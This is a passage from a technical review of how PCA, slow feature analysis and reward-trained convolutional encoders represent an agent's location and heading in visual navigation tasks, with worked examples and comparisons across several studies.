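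To speed up the search, they compared amplitudes, which do not change when the robot turns, before using the full features. In *Performance of Global-Appearance Descriptors in Map Building and Localization Using Omnidirectional Vision*, Payá, Amorós and colleagues (2014) make a similar division without PCA. They decompose each row of a panorama into waves, then estimate position from the amplitudes and then heading from the phases.

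Skočaj and Leonardis compared this kind of search with a linear readout, also using 62 training positions and 100 test images. Their supervised method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted sums of pixels that correlate best with the coordinates and fits a linear regression to them. The errors are in centimetres:

| Method | Features | Fixed heading | Any heading |
|---|---|---|---|
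| PCA, nearest training image | 2 (fixed) or 3 (any) | 77.37 | 210.63 |
| PCA, nearest training image | 10 | 26.16 | 39.46 |
| PCA, interpolated | 10 | 13.04 | not reported |
| CCA, linear regression | 2 (fixed) or 3 (any) | 34.77 | 161.35 |

Much of the 26 cm error comes from the spacing of the training images. On a 60 cm grid, the nearest training position is about 23 cm away on average, and interpolation halved the error.

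Once the robot could turn, the linear readout's error rose more than fourfold. Skočaj and Leonardis attribute this to the small number of features, since CCA can supply only as many as there are coordinates to predict. The error may also have risen because location is uncorrelated with the turning waves, which would affect a linear probe with any number of features.

When features draw on the whole image, a person who blocks part of the view can change every feature whose weights cover that part. In these experiments, ordinary projection broke down when 60% of each panorama was covered. Jogan and Leonardis kept the average error below 60 cm by fitting the features to subsets of pixels and discarding the pixels that fitted badly. In Lange and colleagues' environments, the red target can disturb PCA features in the same way, because they trained the extractor without it. The disturbance may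 help an agent notice the target, but it also makes the pose harder to read while the target is in view.

### What explained variance measures

The eigenvalues show how much of the variation between images a set of features retains. The explained variance of the first k features is

(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (sum of all eigenvalues)

The denominator is the summed variance of all pixels, so a figure of 90% means that the reconstruction from k features fails to capture 10% of the squared deviation from the mean image. Researchers often keep enough features to reach a fixed percentage, and Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common, if subjective, cut-off.

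Explained variance gives large surfaces a lot of weight. Suppose a plain wall moves in and out of view, so that 9,000 pixel values vary together with a standard deviation of 20. A doorway affects another 100 values with a standard deviation of 40, independently of the wall, and everything else is constant. The wall contributes 9,000 × 20² = 3,600,000 to the variance and the doorway 100 × 40² = 160,000. One feature can then explain 95.7% of the variance while containing no information about the doorway. If only the doorway distinguishes the two ends of the room, an agent that sees only this feature cannot tell them apart.

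In Lange and colleagues' experiments, 32 PCA features explained 81.9% of the variance in a star-shaped maze, 91.0% in the four coloured rooms and 92.2% in two rooms joined by a gap. The two-room layout had the highest figure but also the most ambiguous images, because its rooms have identical textures and only a distant skyscraper, visible from some poses, distinguishes them. Many of these images fit a pose in either room, so even features that explained 100% of the variance could not determine the pose.

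A low share of variance doesn't show that the pose is lost, either. In *Learning task-relevant features from robot data*, Vlassis, Bunschoten and Kröse (2001) took 104 panoramas along a robot's path and kept ten PCA components, which held about 60% of the variance. They reduced these to two features, once by taking the first two components and once with a supervised method that used the known positions to choose a combination of the ten. When they plotted the path in each pair of features, the supervised path crossed itself less often, so fewer distant positions had similar features. The ten components therefore contained location information that the first two did not show. The first two PCA eigenvectors were smooth, coarse patterns, while the supervised method gave more weight to fine detail.

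## Why do slowly varying features encode location and heading?

If nothing in a room moves except the agent, its camera image depends only on its pose (its location and heading), so any slowly changing function of the image must encode some part of the pose. Franzius and colleagues also require the room to have enough visual detail that different poses produce different images. Slow feature analysis (SFA) searches for the slowest of these functions, and whether they encode location or heading depends on how the agent moves.

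### What SFA minimises

Suppose o(t) is the image at time t and yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(o(t)) is the value of feature j. SFA chooses the functions gⱼ one after another so that each has the smallest possible Δ-value,

Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

where ẏⱼ is the feature's rate of change and the angle brackets denote an average over time. Each feature must also meet three constraints:

- Its mean is zero: ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0.
- Its variance is 1: ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1.
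- It is uncorrelated with every earlier feature: ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for i < j.

The constraints exclude a constant output, which would have a Δ-value of 0 but contain no information, because its variance is 0. They also stop SFA from making a feature slower just by shrinking it, since halving a feature would cut its Δ-value to a quarter. Without the requirement that features be uncorrelated, every later feature would repeat the slowest one.

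With images at separate time steps, the rate of change becomes the difference between one value and the next. Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, write the Δ-value in this case as

Δ = 2(1 − C)

where C is the correlation between a feature's value at one step and its value at the next. The Δ-value therefore lies between 0 and 4, and a feature that jumps between 1 and −1 at every step reaches the maximum. If someone shuffles the training images, C is close to 0 and Δ close to 2 for every feature, so SFA has nothing left to choose by.

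### The linear algorithm

If the functions are weighted sums of pixels, SFA has three steps, which Lange and colleagues describe as follows:

1. Whiten the data: subtract the mean, then rotate and rescale the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Subtract each whitened data point from the next one in time.
3. Apply PCA to these differences, and keep the directions with the smallest variance.

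After whitening, every direction meets the mean and variance constraints, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. A direction's Δ-value is the variance of the differences along it, so the last step finds the slowest directions exactly. The result doesn't depend on a random starting point, whereas a neural network's often does.

An example with two pixels shows how the method differs from PCA. Let s(t) = √2 sin t be a slow signal with variance 1, and let f(t) = 3√2 sin 20t be a signal with variance 9 that oscillates 20 times faster. The two pixels are mixtures of them:

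p₁ = (s + f)/√2

p₂ = (s − f)/√2

Both pixels have variance 5, and their covariance is −4. PCA first finds (p₁ − p₂)/√2, which equals f and has variance 9. It then finds (p₁ + p₂)/√2, which equals s and has variance 1. If PCA keeps only one feature, it discards the slow signal s.

SFA rescales both signals to variance 1, which turns f into √2 sin 20t. The rates of change are then √2 cos t and 20√2 cos 20t, with mean squares of 1 and 400:

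| Signal | Variance | Rank in PCA | Δ-value | Rank in SFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, slow | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| f, fast | 9 | 1 | 400 | 2 |

SFA would give the same ranking if f had a variance of 0.01 or 1,000, because whitening removes the difference.

The slow feature (p₁ + p₂)/√2 needs only the current values of the two pixels. A low-pass filter averages past values, so it responds late and produces a slow output even from pure noise. Franzius and colleagues point out that SFA can only produce a slow output if the input contains slowly varying information that can be extracted from a single image. If someone picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere, its slow features encode the new location as soon as the next image arrives, while a filtered signal would change gradually.

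### Hierarchical SFA

Weighted sums of pixels can't express every slow property of an image. In the panorama example for PCA, the amplitude of a feature pair stays the same while the agent turns, but computing it requires squaring the features. Nonlinear SFA therefore appends the squares and pairwise products of its inputs to the input list, a step called quadratic expansion, and then applies linear SFA to the result.

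For a whole image of 14,400 numbers, the expanded list would have about 104 million entries. Hierarchical SFA (hSFA) avoids this by starting with small patches and combining them over several layers. Each layer has five steps:

1. Linear SFA reduces the input to a smaller number of slow features.
2. Quadratic expansion adds all squares and products. For example, 32 inputs have 32 squares and 496 products of different inputs, so the list grows to 560.
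3. During training, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to make the result more stable. Without noise, whitening would greatly magnify any direction with almost no variance.
4. A second linear SFA extracts the slowest features from the expanded list.
5. Clipping replaces values above 4 with 4 and values below −4 with −4.

Clipping matters when an image differs from all the training images. Since each layer squares its inputs, a value of 10 could grow to 100 in one layer and 10,000 in the next.

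In the version Lange and colleagues used, the first layer covers the image with 165 overlapping patches of 10 × 10 pixels, spaced 5 pixels apart, and applies the same functions to each patch, much as a convolutional network does. The second layer combines the outputs of 3 × 3 neighbouring patches, and the third combines all of the second layer's outputs into the 32 final features. After three rounds of squaring, these features can be polynomials of up to degree 8 in the pixel values.

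Franzius and colleagues tested how much of this nonlinearity their simulated rat needed. With only weighted sums and a 320° field of view, they obtained seven of the eight best heading features, but only every second location feature. This fits the earlier finding that heading is easier than location to read linearly from a wide view. With a narrow field of view, weighted sums no longer gave the results the theory predicts.

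### Which functions of the pose are slowest

If every pose in an unchanging room has its own image, any function of the image is also a function g(x, y, φ) of the pose. The theory by Franzius and colleagues therefore ignores pixels altogether, and asks which functions of the pose change most slowly as the agent moves. By the chain rule,

ẏ = (∂g/∂x) vₓ + (∂g/∂y) v_y + (∂g/∂φ) ω

where vₓ and v_y are the agent's speeds along the two axes and ω is its turning speed. A feature with unit variance has to change somewhere. It remains slow if it changes mainly in the directions in which the agent moves slowly.

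The best functions solve an equation like the one for the vibrations of a membrane. In a rectangular room with sides Lₓ and L_y, they are products of waves:

g = c · cos(lπx/Lₓ) · cos(mπy/L_y) · cos kφ

Each feature with k above 0 has a second version with sin kφ. Here l and m are the numbers of half waves from wall to wall, k is the number of full waves per turn, and c scales the variance to 1. Any of l, m and k can be 0, but not all three at once, since the feature would then be constant. k must be a whole number because the feature must return to the same value after a full turn.

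The Δ-value of such a feature is

Δ = π²⟨v²⟩(l²/Lₓ² + m²/L_y²) + ⟨ω²⟩k²

where v is the speed along one axis. This formula assumes that the agent visits all poses equally often and that its speeds in x, y and φ are uncorrelated.

The order of the features depends on the relative rotational speed, v_rel, which compares turning, in full circles per second, with walking, in room lengths per second. Dividing the formula by π²⟨v²⟩/Lₓ² leaves a simpler expression with the same order:

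l² + (Lₓ/L_y)² m² + 4 v_rel² k²

Franzius and colleagues simulated an open room with sides in the ratio 3:2 at relative speeds of 32 and 0.08. If x runs along the longer side, the expression has these values:

| The feature varies with | l, m, k | v_rel = 32 | v_rel = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, half a wave | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y, half a wave | 0, 1, 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| x and y | 1, 1, 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
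| heading, one wave per turn | 0, 0, 1 | 4,096 | 0.026 |
| heading, two waves per turn | 0, 0, 2 | 16,384 | 0.102 |
| x and heading | 1, 0, 1 | 4,097 | 1.026 |

At 32, the agent turns so quickly that more than 2,000 pure location features are slower than the first heading feature. At 0.08, it crosses the room many times before completing a turn, so the first twelve features are sines and cosines of heading, with one to six waves per full turn. Location first appears in the thirteenth feature.

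### How well the simulations matched

Franzius and colleagues trained the full network on images from the simulated rat and compared its features with the predicted ones. At a relative speed of 32, none of the first 32 features depended on heading. The slowest feature rose as half a cosine wave from the south wall to the north wall and did not change from east to west. The next had the same shape along the east-west axis and did not change from south to north, and later features had more waves.

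At 0.08, the features hardly depended on location. The first feature followed the sine of the heading and the second followed its cosine. The third had two waves per turn, the fifth had three and the eighth had four. The match was close at both speeds, apart from reversed signs, mirrored patterns and mixtures of features with nearly equal Δ-values. The evidence for this match is a visual comparison of maps and tuning curves, with no numerical measure of fit reported.

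The result also held for fields of view down to 60°, and for smaller or grey images as long as they had at least a few hundred pixels. The choice of wall texture made no difference unless several walls looked alike.

The formula predicts less accurately when its assumptions fail. In a more realistic simulation, the rat's head had to point within 90° of its direction of travel, and v_rel was set to 0.6. The formula then gives 1.44 for heading, so heading should appear right after the first location feature. However, the first of the 32 features to depend noticeably on heading was number 16, possibly because 0.6 describes the random impulses that drive the rat, not its actual speeds. The rat has to turn at walls, which adds rotation.

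The theory also helps explain the order of features for Lange and colleagues' agent. If the agent chooses each of its three actions equally often, it turns by 1/24 of a circle in two out of three steps and walks in the third. Its v_rel is then one twelfth of the room's width in steps, or about 4.2 in a square room 50 steps wide. Location should therefore come first, which agrees with their observation that heading tends to appear in later features. But the formula would put 63 location features ahead of heading, and they recovered heading from only 32 features. The real extractor is limited to certain polynomials of the pixels, so it probably can't produce the finest location patterns, which would leave room for heading.

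### Movement decides what a reader can see

The same room can produce location features or heading features, depending on how the agent explored it during training. If the first few features don't encode heading, the method may still be able to encode it. Heading may appear in later features, or the agent may have turned too quickly.

Franzius and colleagues propose learning rate adaptation to influence whether the features encode location or heading without changing the agent's movements. The algorithm gives less weight to image pairs recorded during fast turns, so heading appears to change more slowly than it does. With the realistic movements described above, the features encoded location without this weighting and heading with it, although the seventh and eighth slow features in the heading version still depended significantly on location. The method also fails if the agent very rarely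 walks quickly relative to its turning.

Learning rate adaptation multiplies the differences between successive data points by weights before PCA. It can also reduce the influence of sudden jumps, such as when a simulator moves the agent to a new starting point. Lange and colleagues did not use it. They note that it works badly with a few discrete actions, because a random agent constantly switches between turning and walking, so the weights average out.

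Speed also affects the shape of the features. Fine waves become shorter where the agent moves slowly. If it walks at half speed near a wall, their wavelength there is about half as long. Franzius and colleagues simulated a rat that moved more slowly at the ends of a corridor than in the middle, and found that the location waves were compressed at the ends. Equal changes of colour on a location map therefore don't always represent equal distances.

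Slow features can also encode other slowly changing influences instead of the pose. In a real building, the direction of sunlight might change more slowly than the agent's location and become the first feature. If the agent rarely moves between rooms, the room's identity also changes slowly. For n rooms, at most n − 1 uncorrelated features can encode the room's identity, and subsequent features combine room and location.

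### Features with equal speeds can mix

In a square room, half a wave along x and half a wave along y have the same Δ-value. If X and Y are these two features, (X + Y)/√2 and (X − Y)/√2 are just as slow, have unit variance and are uncorrelated. Both pairs satisfy SFA's objective equally well, so which one it returns depends on chance differences in the training data. The location maps may then show gradients along the diagonals of the room. In the 3:2 room, three half waves along the long side and two along the short side both have a value of 9, so they can mix in the same way.

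These mixtures remain easy to read because they contain only location, but a tie between location and heading allows mixtures of the two, which are harder to read. In a square room with v_rel = 0.5, the four features X, Y, √2 sin φ and √2 cos φ all have the value 1, so any rotation of them is equally slow. This includes the thorough mixture in the earlier example with equal probe scores. Slowness therefore favours a clean encoding only if location and heading change at clearly different rates.

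### Repeated values and sparse coding

Even a pure location feature can be ambiguous. In a room 6 metres wide, the feature with three half waves peaks both at one wall and 4 metres from it, so the reader also needs the slower features to tell which of the two places the agent is in. The feature with a single half wave is unambiguous because it only rises or only falls across the room.

Franzius and colleagues removed most of the repetition with independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates the slow features to make them as statistically independent as possible. The resulting features are sparse, meaning they are close to zero most of the time and respond strongly only in a small region.

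To see how waves can add up to a single peak, consider a room of width L and the sum

cos(πx/L) + cos(2πx/L) + cos(3πx/L)

It equals 3 at the wall where x = 0 and falls to 0 a quarter of the way across. Beyond that, it never exceeds 0.1 because the waves largely cancel. Different weights put the peak elsewhere, and adding more waves makes it narrower.

When Franzius and colleagues applied ICA to the first 16 slow features at v_rel = 32, most of the resulting components had one peak each, at different locations. In the heading simulation, most peaked at a single direction. These components resemble place cells and head-direction cells, neurons in the rat brain that respond to a particular place or direction.

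ICA only rotates the features, so a linear probe recovers exactly the same information before and after it. A localised feature produced by ICA is easy to interpret because it shows when the agent is near a particular spot, but it gives little information about the agent's position elsewhere. The slowest original feature gives a coordinate everywhere in the room, so ICA can make the encoding less compact for someone who wants x and y from as few numbers as possible.

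The number of slow features that enter the sparse-coding step also matters. In the more realistic simulation, Franzius and colleagues replaced ICA with competitive learning, another sparse-coding method, and obtained clean location and heading features. When they doubled the number of slow inputs, many of the output features depended on both location and heading, because the additional, faster inputs also depended on both. Lange and colleagues obtained location and heading without a sparse-coding step.

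### Places that look the same

If two poses produce the same image, slower features or more training data cannot separate them. In Lange and colleagues' layout with two nearly identical rooms, the slow features therefore took the same values in both.

In the theory, poses with identical views merge into a single point, and the slow features become waves over the views the agent can distinguish. Franzius and colleagues observed that in symmetrical rooms, the features of a rat with a narrow field of view became symmetrical too. On a location map, this symmetry may look like a fine location wave that repeats, but it arises because the views are identical. Combining a repeating wave with slower features can resolve the location, but no combination of features can distinguish poses with identical views. Telling them apart requires earlier images or other information, such as a record of the agent's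 movements.

### The link to the successor representation

Slow features also have a counterpart in reinforcement learning. The successor representation describes a state, such as a position in a corridor, by the states that the agent is likely to visit afterwards. Its entry M_ij is the expected number of visits to state j after starting in state i, where a visit k steps later counts γᵏ and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the matrix P contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step under the agent's policy, then

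M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state itself.

Seabrook and Wiskott prove that SFA and the successor representation produce equivalent wave-like patterns when the input is one-hot, meaning a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current state. A linear feature then assigns one number to each state.

A corridor with three cells is enough to show the connection. At each step, the agent moves left or right with equal probability, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way:

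| From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Apart from the constant pattern, the eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 0, −1) with eigenvalue 0.5 and (1, −2, 1) with eigenvalue −0.5. In this example, the eigenvalue λ is the correlation between successive values of the feature, so the Δ-values are 2(1 − λ), which gives 1 and 3. SFA's first feature is therefore (1, 0, −1), which is half a wave from one end of the corridor to the other.

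The successor representation has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/(1 − γλ). For γ = 0.9, these are 1.82 for the slow pattern and 0.69 for the fast one, so the slowest feature has the largest eigenvalue.

Multiplying M by the list of immediate rewards gives the expected future reward of each state. This enlarges slow patterns in the rewards and shrinks fast ones, so a few slow features may approximate future reward well. The equivalence applies to one-hot inputs and linear functions, not to hSFA on images, so it doesn't show that a PPO agent with a camera will learn faster from slow features.

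The correspondence between slow features and the successor representation also needs an adjustment if the agent's movement looks different when played backwards, as it does for an agent that can walk forwards but not backwards. The eigenvectors of the successor representation then usually have complex entries, while slow features are always real, so SFA corresponds to a version of the successor representation that averages the forward process with its time reversal.

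### What training requires

SFA can only find features that vary slowly across the images it receives. Lange and colleagues stress that the training images must be a representative sample of the combinations of location and heading that the agent may meet later. If the agent always faces north on the left side of a room and south on the right, a feature that follows heading cannot be distinguished during training from one that follows location.

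With too little data, SFA can also find functions that change slowly only along the recorded path. Franzius and colleagues saw this when the rat's path rarely crossed itself. They used 100,000 time points per layer, but 5,000 were enough for the general pattern if these included a few laps across the whole room.

A separate problem is that hSFA trains its layers one after another, starting with the patches, and doesn't go back to adjust earlier ones. Each linear SFA step produces the slowest outputs it can from its inputs, but the whole stack may not. The first layer keeps what is slow within a patch, and may discard information that would have helped a later layer find an even slower feature. Lange and colleagues' claim that the outputs must be the slowest the architecture can produce therefore doesn't follow. Training all layers of a neural network together requires a slowness loss that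 gradient descent can optimise.

Standard SFA also needs all the training images before it starts, so it can't learn while the agent explores a new place. *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations* (Luciw, Kompella and colleagues, 2013) uses incremental SFA, which updates its features after every image. It replaces the two PCA steps of the linear algorithm with running estimates. The first estimates the largest components of the images for whitening, and the second estimates the directions in which the whitened images change least. Incremental SFA can give recent images more weight, so it may also suit an environment that changes over time.

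Slow features were tested as part of a larger system on the humanoid robot iCub. In one set-up, the robot moved its arm at random and knocked over an object in its view. Because the arm moved constantly while the object rarely changed, the slow features indicated whether the robot had disturbed the object, regardless of the angle of its shoulder.

With incremental SFA, the agent does not need to collect all images in advance, but it still has to visit the poses it will encode. Continuous updates can also overwrite what the features encoded before. Luciw and colleagues avoided this by freezing each set of features once it had become reliable and storing it in a library. Freezing also helps people interpret the features, because a location map is valid only while the feature it describes stays the same.

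## What does a convolutional encoder learn, and how far does its training signal decide it?

PCA and SFA each have a built-in definition of a good feature, whereas NatureCNN learns whatever features help the agent collect reward. These may represent the pose, but a simpler property of the image is often enough.

### From an image to 512 features

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter is a set of weights, and at each position the layer computes the weighted sum of the values under the filter. NatureCNN has three such layers, followed by a fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. After each layer, the network replaces negative values with zero.

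Lange and colleagues list the filter sizes and steps. If the filters never extend past the edge of the image, a picture of 60 × 80 pixels passes through the network as follows:

| Layer | Filter | Step | Output | Pixels behind one output value | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 14 × 19 places, 32 channels | 8 × 8 | 6,176 |
| Convolution 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 6 × 8 places, 64 channels | 20 × 20 | 32,832 |
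| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 4 × 6 places, 64 channels | 36 × 36 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | – | – | 512 features | nearly the whole image | 786,944 |

A channel is the output of one filter at every position in its input. If the red box appears on the left of the image, a first-layer filter that responds to red gives high values on the left of its 14 × 19 grid. The next two layers combine neighbouring values, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as a red surface standing on the floor. When the agent turns, the same responses move to other positions in the grid.

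The fully connected layer has a separate weight for each place and channel, so one of its features can add the red on the left and subtract the red on the right. This layer contains 91% of the encoder's parameters, and it is where an object's position in the image becomes part of a single feature.

### Why the features have no natural order

The first NatureCNN feature has no special role, unlike the first feature of PCA or SFA. Swapping features 1 and 300, along with the policy's weights for them, leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. So does doubling a feature and halving the policy's weights for it.

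The policy can also undo many mixtures. Let a be the amount of red in the left half of the image and b the amount in the right half, and suppose the agent's preference for turning left is a − b. Another encoder might output

p = a + b and q = a + 2b

Neither value is ever negative, so replacing negative values has no effect on them. The policy can recover the same preference by computing 3p − 2q. Both agents choose the same actions in every image and earn the same reward, although only the first has a separate feature for each side. Reward therefore does not favor a network that represents each quantity with a single feature.

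The network can't produce every possible mixture, because its features can't be negative. But it still has far more freedom than SFA, whose features, when their speeds differ, are unique except for their signs.

When Lange and colleagues applied PCA to the 512 features, the first six components accounted for 68% of the variance in the star-shaped maze, 89% in the two-room layout and 75% in the four coloured rooms. This may be because many features are near copies or mixtures of others, or because a few vary much more than the rest.

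### What reward favours

PPO lets the agent act for a while and then computes an advantage A for each action, which measures how much better things went than the agent's value estimate had predicted. It then changes the network to increase the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Lange and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If the agent turned left with a probability of 0.40 and the advantage was positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.44 and then stays flat. To change the probability, the algorithm works backwards through the layers and computes how each weight affected it. PPO also trains the value estimate, which uses the same features.

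In Miniworld, the training signal from an image can push that image's 512 features along only three directions in a single update. The policy computes three scores from the features, one for each action, and the value layer computes one number. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the agent's output depends on only three independent weighted sums of the features. These sums define the three directions, which shift during training.

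A probe may still find information about the pose in the other 509 directions, because training doesn't remove what the random starting weights passed on.

The three sums must separate images in which the agent should act differently or can expect different amounts of reward. In the one-room task, it matters whether the box is on the left, in the centre, on the right or out of view, and how large it appears. These properties give the box's direction and distance from the agent. Even if the box always stood in the same place, they would only narrow the agent's position to a circle around it.

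Knowing its pose helps the agent when the target is in a fixed place but out of sight. In one version of the star-shaped maze, the target is always at the end of the same arm, and the agent starts in the central room facing a random direction. An agent that recognised its heading could turn the right way immediately. With a limit of 1,500 steps, an agent would earn 0.995 for arriving after 40 steps and 0.947 after 400. PPO also discounts later rewards, by default at 1% per step, which reduces their values at the start of the episode to about 0.67 and 0.017, so the training signal strongly favoured the faster route.

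Even so, the best of the five NatureCNN agents walked to the target when it was visible and walked in circles otherwise. When the target's place was random, the best agent turned on the spot until the target appeared. Using the pose would have earned more reward in the first case, but the agent did not learn to do this, probably because it can improve quickly by responding to red, while responding to its heading increases reward only once both the features and the policy have changed.

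### An auxiliary loss for position

If reward doesn't lead the network to represent position, a researcher can add a second training objective, called an auxiliary loss, that does. The foraging agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, which had to find food and water and avoid predators, learned with such a loss. Their world was a grid of 96 × 96 cells with a new arrangement in every episode, and the agent saw only the 9 × 11 cells around it. At each step it received

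0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

This gives 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, wherever the agent is. A small extra part of the network predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point. The auxiliary loss was the squared distance between this prediction and the true position, and it had a weight of 0.025 in the total loss. The simulator supplied the true position, so these agents learned partly from labels.

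After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict position from the agent's 512 internal numbers, using the first 75% of each episode for fitting and the last 25% for testing. For agents trained with the auxiliary loss, the probe did better than chance even for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. For agents trained without the loss, it did no better than chance. These agents also performed worse in large arenas, but not in small ones.

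The success with the loss was expected, since training had already required another part of the network to read position from the same numbers. The failure without it is more informative, because reward alone did not produce a readable code even though position would have helped in large arenas. This also limits the claim in the paper's abstract that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics", at least for the position code.

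The result doesn't carry over directly to NatureCNN. The foraging agent's view covered about 1% of a world it had never seen, so it usually had to track its own movements to know its position, and its recurrent network gave it the memory to do so. NatureCNN has no memory, but its images come from a layout that never changes. Many of these images determine the pose, so the network only has to pass on what is already in the image. Lange and colleagues therefore had to measure separately what NatureCNN encodes.

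The network's structure also mattered. When the researchers removed 90% of its connections during training, the agents performed about as well as before, but the probe predicted position moderately better.

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found clear location maps in agents trained with reward alone. Their agents had to reach a fixed corner of a square maze. The agents also had recurrent networks, but instead of images they received the colour and distance of the wall along 12 lines of sight. Some units responded mainly in certain corners or along a corridor, while others had noisy maps. The maps became smoother early in training, as the agents learned the way.

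This shows that reward can produce features related to location when the target stays in one place. However, location is easier to compute from distances to walls than from camera images. The maps may also be smoother simply because Liu and Borisyuk recorded them while each agent followed its own policy. A trained agent tends to cross a given spot in the same direction each time, so a unit that depends on heading will have a smoother map even if the unit itself hasn't changed.

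### Agents that search for a target image

Reward can also make features depend on the agent's goal. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (2020) examined an agent rewarded for reaching the view shown in a target image. The best action at a given spot depends on the target, so the agent needs features that differ between targets even when its pose is the same.

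The study collected 20 feature vectors for each location, using different combinations of camera direction and target. Each vector had 512 numbers. The distance between two vectors correlated only weakly with the distance between their locations. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors clustered by target image, and two clusters mixed because their targets looked very similar.

The features may still encode location despite this weak correlation. Suppose changing the target moves the features by 10 units, and walking across the room moves them by 1 unit in another direction. Two vectors from the same spot with different targets are then 10 times as far apart as two from opposite ends of the room with the same target, but a linear probe could still recover the location exactly.

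A stricter test is whether the features support geometric tasks. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* used decoders to test interpolation between known locations, such as finding the midpoint of two of them. It compared the agent's features with a representation that the researchers designed to be geometrically consistent. In that representation, information about which visual details persist as the camera moves could improve performance on geometric tasks. Distant details persist longer than nearby ones, so they help relate one location to another. An agent rewarded only for reaching target images has no separate objective that favours geometric consistency.

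### Training a neural network for slowness

Lange and colleagues tried to separate the effects of architecture and training signal with a second convolutional network, CustomCNN, which has layers modeled on those of hSFA but learns from reward. Agents using CustomCNN did worse than those using NatureCNN in all four tasks. The researchers concluded that hSFA encodes location because of slowness rather than its architecture.

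The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred what CustomCNN encodes from its agents' behaviour. They published location maps and heading plots only for the other extractors. The architectures also differ in that the last layer of hSFA combines information from the whole image, whereas the last convolution in CustomCNN combines only the channels at each position. A more direct test would be to train the same network once with reward and once for slowness, then apply the same probes to both versions.

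*Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2019) makes such a test possible. Its method adds a whitening layer to the end of any neural network that gradient descent can train, which rescales and recombines the outputs so that they approximately meet SFA's constraints. Gradient descent can then train all the layers together to make the final outputs slower, whereas hSFA trains the layers one at a time.

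Another approach is to replace the constraints with penalties. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds three losses for a network with d features:

- Slowness: (1/(T − 1)) Σ_t ‖y_t − y_{t−1}‖²
- Variance: (1/d) Σ_j (C_jj − 1)²
- Correlation: (1/(d(d − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

Here y_t is the list of features at time t, T is the number of time steps and C is the covariance matrix of the features. The second loss is zero if every feature has variance 1, and the third is zero if no two features are correlated.

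With equal weights, however, these losses may favor duplicate features. Suppose the slowest of a network's 32 features has a Δ-value of 0.001. A second copy of it adds about 0.003 to the total loss, 0.001 from slowness and 0.002 from correlation. A new, uncorrelated feature with a Δ-value of 0.01 adds about 0.009, even at the variance that gives the lowest loss. The copy therefore adds less to the loss, although it contains no new information. Giving the constraints more weight reduces this problem, and a whitening layer largely avoids it by preventing correlated outputs.

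Neither approach is enough to put one quantity in each feature. For example, if two uncorrelated features have Δ-values of 0.01 and 0.09, and their rates of change are also uncorrelated, rotating them by 45° gives two mixtures that each have a Δ-value of 0.05. The sum is still 0.10, and the mixtures still meet the constraints. A loss that only sums the Δ-values therefore finds the space spanned by the right features, but not the individual features. Applying ordinary linear SFA to the network's outputs after training can separate and order them.

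For future research, Belikov suggests applying the three losses to features that take the agent's actions into account, so that the features might capture slow properties the agent can control. Other researchers have already used slowness as an auxiliary loss for agents in the video game ViZDoom.

### World models that predict the next features

A world model predicts how observations will change after an action. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, without reward or position labels. If z_t is the representation at time t and ẑ_{t+1} is the prediction for the next step, the main loss is

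‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

If the predictor always returned the current features, the prediction loss would be the slowness loss. But the predictor receives the action, so a feature can change quickly without increasing the loss, provided the change is predictable. In Miniworld, for example, each turn changes the heading by exactly 15°. A slowness loss penalises a heading feature for this change, even though a good predictor can predict it from the action.

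As with slowness, a constant output would make the loss zero. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second loss that pushes the features towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. It projects the features onto 1,024 random directions and tests the distribution along each. Since the target distribution looks the same after any rotation, this loss also doesn't push any single feature to represent x or y.

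In Singh's August 2026 reproduction, a small neural network recovered position in the two-room task with an R² of 0.9994, compared with 0.9977 for the linear probe. The typical error was thus about 2% of the standard deviation of position for the network and 5% for the linear probe.

These figures come from a training run whose predictor stopped improving early. In a corrected run, the predictor's loss was 36 times lower, but the probe scores were almost the same, at 0.9971 and 0.9994, so better prediction did not make position easier to read. The features' effective rank, which estimates how many directions they use, was 18.6 out of 192 in the first run and 67.8 in the corrected one. The probe scores did not reflect this difference, so they can't show how compact the encoding is.

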